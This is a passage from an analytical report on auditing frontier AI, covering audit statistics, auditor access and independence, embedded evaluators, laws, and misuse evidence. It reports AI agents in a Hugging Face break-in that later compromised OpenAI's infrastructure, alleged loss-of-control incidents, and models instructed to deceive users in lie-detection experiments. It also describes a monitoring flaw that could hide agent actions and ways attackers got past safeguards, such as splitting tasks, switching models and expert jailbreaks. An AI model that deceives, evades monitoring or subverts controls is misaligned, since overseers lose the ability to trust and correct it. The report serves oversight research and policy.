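Because developers change their models so often, auditors have to certify them again and again, and each audit gives a failing version another chance to pass by luck.

deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 audits. In each audit, there was a 70% chance that the version under test was acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its failure rate was exactly at the 5% limit, which counts as failing. He compared three ways of setting the standard. An auditor can allow the same 5% risk of a false pass every time. It can halve the allowed risk at each audit, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Or it can use a method called alpha-investing, which gives it a budget of risk that each audit draws on and each pass partly refills.

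| Standard | Sequences with at least one false pass | Acceptable versions that passed | False passes as a share of all passes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk each time | 23.1% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| Risk halved each time | 1.0% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92.1% | 2.7% |

Halving prevents nearly all false passes, but by about the fifteenth audit almost no system can pass, even a good one. deVadoss regards this as a trade-off and sees merit in alpha-investing, because it limits the share of certified systems that are unacceptable. In his simulation, though, alpha-investing did worse on every measure than repeating the same test. Its guarantee would matter if most versions were bad. If nine in ten were at the limit, about a quarter of the passes under the repeated test would be false, whereas alpha-investing becomes stricter after each failed audit.

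False passes occur mainly among borderline systems. When the bad versions failed 8% of the time instead of 5%, the repeated test produced a false pass in only 0.02% of sequences. A regulator could reasonably tolerate a few borderline passes, but it should be less tolerant of a company that keeps resubmitting the same borderline system. The simulation implies that such a system would pass about 3.6% of the time, so 24 attempts would give the company a 59% chance of at least one certificate.

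A company could also split one product into several and claim a separate risk allowance for each. deVadoss would therefore set a single allowance for the whole company and let the company divide it among its products. The regulator would have to know which products belong to which company, which is not always obvious when other firms sell them under their own names.

### How much of the model an auditor needs to see

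Auditors usually ask for more access to a model than developers want to give. Goyal and colleagues investigated how much access helps, and whether an auditor could make do with more data or computing power instead. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied what each probe could use:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's answer, or also the probabilities behind the answer, or also the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
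- **Data.** The probe received fewer or more of the model's responses.
- **Computing power.** The probe had fewer or more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

Goyal and colleagues trained every combination 64 times, with different random draws, on three tasks.

The probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data for this task. Probes used between 4 and 100 queries and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because anyone can calculate the gap from enough of the model's answers.

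Goyal and colleagues tested whether probes could detect when a developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They used 1,500 small classifiers, between 1 and 1,400 queries per model, and probes with 500 to 100,000 parameters. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probes' AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 made little difference.

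The experiment tested careful cheating, in which each substitute response had about the same confidence as the true one. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder substitution, they could detect nearly all of it from the raw score alone. They did not test a developer that answers auditors with a different, safer model. In that case, every layer would be consistent with the auditor's input, so an auditor using this probe might well detect nothing wrong.

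**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral with 24 billion parameters, Gemma with 27 billion, Llama with 70 billion and Qwen with 72 billion. A hidden instruction told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a simple statement was true. The probe saw between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, but never the instruction, and had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters. With the largest probe, the average AUROC for the four models was as follows:

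| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Access to deeper layers added little, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer could therefore refuse access to most of its model without weakening this kind of audit much.

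Averages hide large differences between the models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.883, against 0.849 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer, so more data could replace access to the model's internals. On Gemma the two were practically equal. On Qwen, the hidden layer gave 0.983 and the extra data only 0.884. A law that set the level of access based on one model could easily set the wrong level for another.

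### How far these results apply to frontier models

The probes did much worse with kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the familiar kind and 0.67 for new ones. In one new kind, the model chose a wrong answer to a dangerous question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. For these lies, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data often made the probes worse at recognising new kinds of lie, presumably because they learned the peculiarities of the staged lies they were trained on.

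This is a serious problem for auditing behaviour in use, because the auditor has to train the detector on staged lies, and real lies may differ from them. Real lies are probably also much rarer than in the experiment, where roughly half the transcripts contained a lie. Suppose a model lies in one reply in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. In a million replies, it would flag 900 lies and 49,950 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be right. The detector could help judges decide which conversations to read, but it couldn't replace them.

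The small classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had 56 hidden units in total, so their results provide almost no evidence of how large the same effects would be in a frontier model. The reasoning behind the results carries over better. An auditor who samples the right people can see a difference in average treatment between groups in any model's outputs. And if a developer substitutes one plausible answer for another, an auditor who sees only answers will struggle to notice, whatever the size of the model.

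The lie-detection results are closer to practice, but they cover only one kind of task, on benchmark data, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues say the question remains open for large models and other kinds of audit. They add that better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so their results show the least that an auditor could do. Unlike real auditors, however, the researchers knew which replies were lies when they trained their probes. Real auditors are also short of time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

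### Which claims each kind of access can support

Goyal and colleagues varied how deeply an auditor could examine a model, while deVadoss's sealed audit gives the auditor access to how a model is used. An auditor can have either kind of access without the other, and they support different claims.

| What the auditor can examine | Claims it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's own requests | How often the model fails on those requests, and whether it treats groups differently | The requests may be unlike real use, and the model may recognise them |
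| Hidden layers during those tests | Whether the model registered the test as a test, and whether a reply resembles a known kind of lie | Detectors may miss new kinds of lie |
| A sealed sample of live conversations | How often the system makes recognisable errors in use | Judges make mistakes, and the sample may leave out some customers or contain too few people from small groups |
| Live conversations and the hidden layers behind them | Whether known kinds of lie occur with real users | Most flags will be false alarms if lies are rare |
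| Live conversations linked to later events, such as hospital records | How often people come to harm | Hardly anyone collects such records |

After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR's investigators could study what the agents had written to one another but, as Goyal and colleagues note, could not query the main model involved. That access is enough to reconstruct an incident, but not to estimate how often the model would do the same again.

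Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and developers can bargain over access, with a developer offering more data where it won't open its model. This could work for detecting fairness gaps, and for detecting lies in some models. But if the regulator wants to know how a model behaves in use, more test queries are a poor substitute for live conversations, just as more laboratory tests would have been for driving the Volkswagens on a road. Regulators should therefore ask for a sealed sample of conversations first, and for access to hidden layers when they suspect deception.

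## Who should choose and pay the auditors, and what may they see and publish?

An auditor can see everything it needs and still write a false report, because the company under audit may hire someone else next time. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

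### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. A plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the regulator a report. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm caught misreporting could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings and having a laboratory analyse them usually cost more than that, so presumably some auditors never took the readings.

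The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half stayed under the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
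- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution within the limit when the back-check found it above. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

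The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show which of them produced the results. But a hypothetical example illustrates why the choice of auditor may matter. Suppose a false report lets an auditor keep a client worth $1 million, and a back-check exposes it one time in five. Exposure must then cost the auditor more than $5 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If the client can't choose its auditor, the false report earns the auditor nothing, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

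Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs in at least three ways. First, two people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was a failure, which makes an audit harder to check than a chimney measurement that a second inspector can repeat. This problem looks manageable. If an auditor had judged a sealed sample of live conversations, a second team could judge a random fifth of them again. Second, there are few developers and qualified auditors. This is harder to get round, since choosing at random from three or four firms still leaves everyone dependent on a few relationships. Third, Gujarat's regulator penalised plants that exceeded numerical limits, but an honest report on a frontier model may have no consequences if no rule limits how often the model may fail.

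### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in demand for this work. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

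| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and selected documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Undisclosed systems and long-running concealment |
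| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, training data, internal messages about safety, any process the auditor wants to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs across the company's computers, and sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't think the upper two levels are feasible yet.

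An accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may run dozens of versions of a model, and the one it shows an auditor may be the best behaved. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, ran partly on an internal model, which an audit of its public products would not have covered. The developer can also change a system after the audit while keeping the same model, by loosening a filter, adding a tool or sending some requests to a different model. At the second level, auditors would therefore build a statistical signature of the model's answers to check that the model they tested is the one in use. At the third, software would monitor continuously for such changes, and certificates would weaken automatically when something important changed.

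A signature can confirm which model is answering the public, but not who is using it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm, yet the access they list for the first two levels includes no sample of live conversations. An auditor could therefore complete a second-level audit without learning the mix of uses, q.

Brundage and colleagues also tighten their independence rules as the levels rise. First-level auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. Second-level auditors must also have other sources of revenue and wait before moving between audit work and industry. The developer may pay the auditor at these two levels, but someone else must pay at the third. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but the Gujarat results suggest that outside payment should start at the first level. The technical obstacles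 to a third-level audit don't affect who can pay the fee, and Gujarat paid auditors centrally for three one-day visits a year.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of public companies since 2002. The new body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The American board decides who may audit public companies and can fine auditors who do it badly, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

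### Six days at OpenAI

In 2026, evaluators negotiated their working terms directly with developers. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in had better terms, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They were to answer seven agreed questions about what the agents did between late June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent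 a recurrence.

They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

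The return visits mattered because the investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on the third visit, after pointing out that their data were incomplete. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

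The most useful evidence on independence is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and it would be unfair to treat their candour as proof of a whitewash. But the footnote shows that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent, because a non-profit can fear losing access just as Gujarat's auditors feared losing fees.

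The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another review from the same summer, in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents under escort, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received 61 pages. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

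### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that their companies would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on a developer's premises with continuing access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access".

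Evaluators responded within a week with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for full editorial control and says that developers should not own evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. These conditions are sensible, but Gujarat's old system might have met them, because a plant could pay the same fee whatever the auditor found and still hire a different auditor the next year.

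Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed the pledges, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

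Anthropic replied that Reuters's report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. A contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and a company that can delete any confidential fact doesn't need to approve the whole text.

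On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut. Other evaluators work on more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

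OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed of those made public. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

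Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can talk freely only to pre-approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October.

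| Work in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, review of monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 agent messages and files | OpenAI could redact any non-public facts beyond scope and terms |
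| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Redactions for confidentiality; staff statements need confirmation |

The terms for publication have improved faster than most voluntary arrangements do. The bigger gap is in what the evaluators may see. METR may not see Anthropic's customer data, legal advice or model designs. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and on use inside the company. METR might still learn something about public use from totals like those Anthropic's Clio system produces. But under the announced terms, no outsider gets a random sample of live conversations, so none could check how often either company's model fails people in crisis.

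Testing a developer's claims has a similar limit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove a developer's safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Specific claims are easier to refute than general assurances. But evaluators have nothing to test if a developer makes no claim about, for example, how its model treats a 15-year-old in distress.

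### What the laws and bills would change

The White House accord that leading developers signed in September commits them to independent evaluation, but Reuters noted that the one-page text does not specify how the evaluation should work. The accord is voluntary, so in practice each developer picks its evaluator, agrees any payment and negotiates who reads the results. The evaluator does not need a license. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's November announcement both cite the accord, but their terms differ considerably.

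Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 deal with the quality of auditors. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection against lawsuits. The certifying bodies would report each year to the attorney general and the legislature. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report misconduct by them. Under either bill, a developer could still look for a lenient auditor. In Gujarat, where auditors were certified and could be struck off, 29% of their reports were still false.

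Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, so a developer with something to hide can't decline one, as it can under the accord or SB 813. But a mandate doesn't make the auditor honest. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, and plants complied by buying cheap ones. Any such mandate should be judged by whether the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the state receives the full report or only the publishable version.

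As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could override Illinois's audit duty, and whether American developers had to be audited would then depend on the bill's own audit provisions. Under Lori Trahan's reported rewrite, Illinois could keep a stricter audit duty.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark (who later co-founded Anthropic) and Gillian Hadfield suggested a more ambitious arrangement. The government sets targets for outcomes and licenses private regulators to make sure companies meet them. Every company must hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better methods. They may also have powers that auditors lack, such as imposing fines.

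A private regulator may save money by checking companies less carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models when this happens. Each regulator chooses whether to be careful, which costs 1 unit more than being lax. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to be safe.

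The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty of 1.2 rewards them for each unsafe company they catch. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, every regulator receives 1.2 in advance but must return it if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company. The regulator's profit then depends on how companies behave:

| Companies are | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
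|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The important row is the middle one, where a careful regulator makes companies behave, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then becomes lax, and companies become unsafe again. A bounty of 1.2 would not cover the cost of care even if every company was unsafe, because a 60% chance of 1.2 is worth only 0.72. But a larger bounty wouldn't solve the problem, because a careful regulator would still have nothing to collect once companies adapted to it. The vigilant incentive works in this row because it pays the regulator for deterring unsafe conduct.

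Regulators can grow lax under the vigilant incentive too. If companies become safe out of habit, a regulator that stops checking keeps the full 1.2 instead of 0.2. Standards then slip until a company notices that nobody is checking. Bova and colleagues compare complacent regulators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

Their solution also assumes that the government learns of every unsafe company a regulator missed. Suppose it learns of only a share v. In the middle row, a lax regulator then keeps its payment with probability 1 − v and earns 1.2 × (1 − v) on average, so care pays only if

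1.2 × v > 1

The government would have to find more than 83% of the failures that its licensed regulators missed. If it found only 10%, it would need to pay each regulator more than ten times the cost of being careful. This design is cheap only if the government can monitor developers well, but governments turn to private regulators partly because they can't do that themselves.

Bova and colleagues find that the market in their model balances safety against needless restriction better than direct government regulation does. Their result would be more persuasive if companies in the model could choose their regulator. The model matches companies to regulators, so no company can seek out a lax one, which is the problem that Gujarat exposed most clearly. It also assumes 50 companies and 50 regulators that gradually copy whoever does best, which poorly describes a few frontier developers with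 large legal departments.

### Government inspectors or private auditors

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The parallel is weak because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank examiner works for the state, and the bank cannot choose her, remove her or negotiate which questions she may ask.

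Government inspectors would have other advantages. A law could let them read every redacted passage and, under strict rules, see customer data. They could also look beyond a single agreed incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute the number, but Wijk and colleagues could not have checked it because their terms confined them to one incident.

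But government inspectors have failed before. The court in Gujarat ordered private audits because government inspections seemed not to be working, and the regulator there was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Frontier developers are few enough to inspect, but governments would struggle to hire people who understand the models, because developers want the same people and pay much more. A government may also want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or be one of their largest customers. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most work, partly because they don't expect governments to have enough expertise or move quickly enough, but they think the highest level of assurance would probably need government involvement.

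The Gujarat trial suggests a way to divide the work between a public body and private auditors. The public body could assign each developer an auditor from a list of qualified firms, pay the auditor from a levy on all developers, and read the unredacted report. It would need only enough experts of its own to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues give a rough price of $1 million for a second-level audit, so two a year for each of ten developers would cost about $20 million, and repeating a fifth of the work would cost perhaps $4 million more. The auditors could publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, and the public body could settle disputes over trade secrets.

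Such a body would still need a legal right to see the conversations themselves, including those of customers with "zero retention" agreements, because an auditor's contract with OpenAI or Anthropic cannot override that company's contract with a customer such as a hospital.

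## What changes when people misuse the model deliberately?

Even a public body that could read every conversation would learn little about deliberate misuse from a model's average failure rate. Attackers, unlike people in crisis, search for the words that make a chatbot fail, and once they find a request that works, they can keep using it.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop all but 0.1% of harmful requests in a test. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes k attempts gets through at least once with probability

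1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

If a model fails on 0.1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance after 5,000. The attacker can then repeat the successful request, which raises the failure rate for that user from 0.1% to nearly 100% until the developer notices. The model's overall failure rate hardly changes, because a few thousand requests barely affect an average over billions. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts than this calculation predicts, while one who keeps making the same mistake may never succeed.

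Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building surveillance tools, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The safeguards worked less consistently when the group divided the work into smaller tasks. A regulator that tested Claude only with openly malicious requests might have measured a 90% refusal rate without learning how well the safeguards worked against this group.

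Attackers can also switch models. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent the request to a competitor's model. This would improve Anthropic's record without stopping the research. If a single success is enough to cause a disaster, the danger depends on the least protected model capable of helping, and no developer's own failure rate measures that.

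A regulator could set a limit on the worst case instead. It couldn't simply forbid all successful misuse, because skilled testers nearly always find a way round a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had got past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the effort needed varied widely. Its experts took about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later.

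The time experts need to get past a model's safeguards is a better basis for a standard than an average failure rate, because it measures the obstacle an attacker faces. But seven hours is not long for a determined group, and anyone who succeeds can tell others how. A regulator would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed its safeguards or attackers discovered new methods.

### How little a clean record proves

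A developer may object that millions of people have used its model and nobody has come to serious harm. Let n be the number of independent uses so far, and p the chance that any one use causes harm. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

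After a million harmless uses, the upper bound on the rate of harm is three per million uses, so the record is compatible with 3,000 harms in the next billion. To lower the bound to one harm per billion uses, the developer would need three billion harmless uses.

The rule also holds only if the developer would notice every harm. If the developer notices only a share s of harms, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s).

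| Clean uses | Share of harms noticed | Upper bound on harms per billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 3 |
| 1 billion | 10% | 30 |

For misuse, n should count only attacks, because harmless conversations don't show how well the safeguards resist them. If a million conversations without a successful misuse include only 20 independent attacks, regulators can conclude only that attacks succeed less than about 14% of the time. Twenty attempts by the same person would be weaker evidence, because they aren't independent.

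A clean record is still useful evidence about common harms. If a harm occurred once in 10,000 uses, a million uses would produce about 100 cases, and somebody would probably have noticed at least one. But even for common harms, the calculation assumes that future use will resemble past use, and attackers may ignore a new model for months and then all use the same trick within a week after someone publishes it.

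### What threat reports count

Most public evidence about misuse comes from threat reports, in which developers describe operations they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's latest report covers December 2025 to August 2026, with cases ranging from fake dating apps to software for guided rockets. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so the report can't show how common misuse is.

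It can be hard to decide what counts as misuse. In five biological cases, scientists asked for help with research that could contribute to vaccines or to weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries to protect them. Withholding the names is fair to the scientists, but it prevents outside experts from checking the company's judgement.

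OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network could be a handful of accounts or a large organisation, so the total is a poor measure of the scale of misuse. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, but it did not disclose how many accounts there were or who ultimately ran them.

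OpenAI tried to measure the effect of these operations. It rated the Russian one a five on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it has given, partly because politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its material. Much of what OpenAI knows comes from reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT for their superiors. CNA notes that OpenAI couldn't confirm all the claims in these reports, and that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. A developer may therefore not learn how much harm an attacker did, even if it reads the attacker's private reports.

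The reports also helped OpenAI catch them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that using AI as a shortcut had helped expose the operators. Operators who wrote their own reports would have been harder to find, so threat reports probably overrepresent careless attackers.

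The best statistics come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and how much damage was possible. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the researchers concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

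Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise in the higher-risk share of banned accounts. Suppose 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk attackers in both halves, but went from catching 20% of the higher-risk ones to catching 50%, the higher-risk share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues have some evidence that detection doesn't explain the whole rise, since more of the later accounts belonged to attackers working inside networks they had already broken into. But better detection could have revealed more of those accounts too.

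Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that Google said on 16 November that it had, for the first time, identified attackers who used AI to find and exploit software flaws without a person directing each step. Attackers may have begun doing this recently, or Google may have become better at finding them.

### Why looking harder can cost more

A developer's records of misuse, like its safety studies, can help victims sue. The legal risk is greatest when the developer finds an attacker but fails to keep them out. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. If someone who regained access this way later caused harm, the victims could argue that the company had known whom to watch for.

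Suppose 1,000 people use a model for crime, and each has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of harm to a victim. If the developer doesn't monitor its users, there will be about ten victims. Each victim has a 10% chance of proving that the developer was careless, so the developer expects to pay $10 million.

Thorough monitoring finds 800 of the criminals, but 200 of those return under new names. With the 200 the developer never found, that leaves 400 criminals and about four victims. The two victims of undetected criminals still have a 10% chance each of winning. The two victims of returning criminals have a 60% chance each, because they can use the developer's files as evidence.

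| | No monitoring | Thorough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 10 | 4 |
| Total harm | $100 million | $40 million |
| Expected damages, if victims must prove carelessness | $10 million | $14 million |
| Expected damages, if the developer pays for all harm | $100 million | $40 million |

Monitoring prevents $60 million of harm but adds $4 million to the developer's expected damages, on top of the cost of monitoring. Strict liability would remove this disincentive if victims could trace every harm to the model. Courts could also remove it by treating a failure to monitor as careless. If that raised victims' chance of winning against a developer that didn't monitor from 10% to 20%, the developer's expected damages would be $20 million, and monitoring would save it $6 million before the cost of monitoring.

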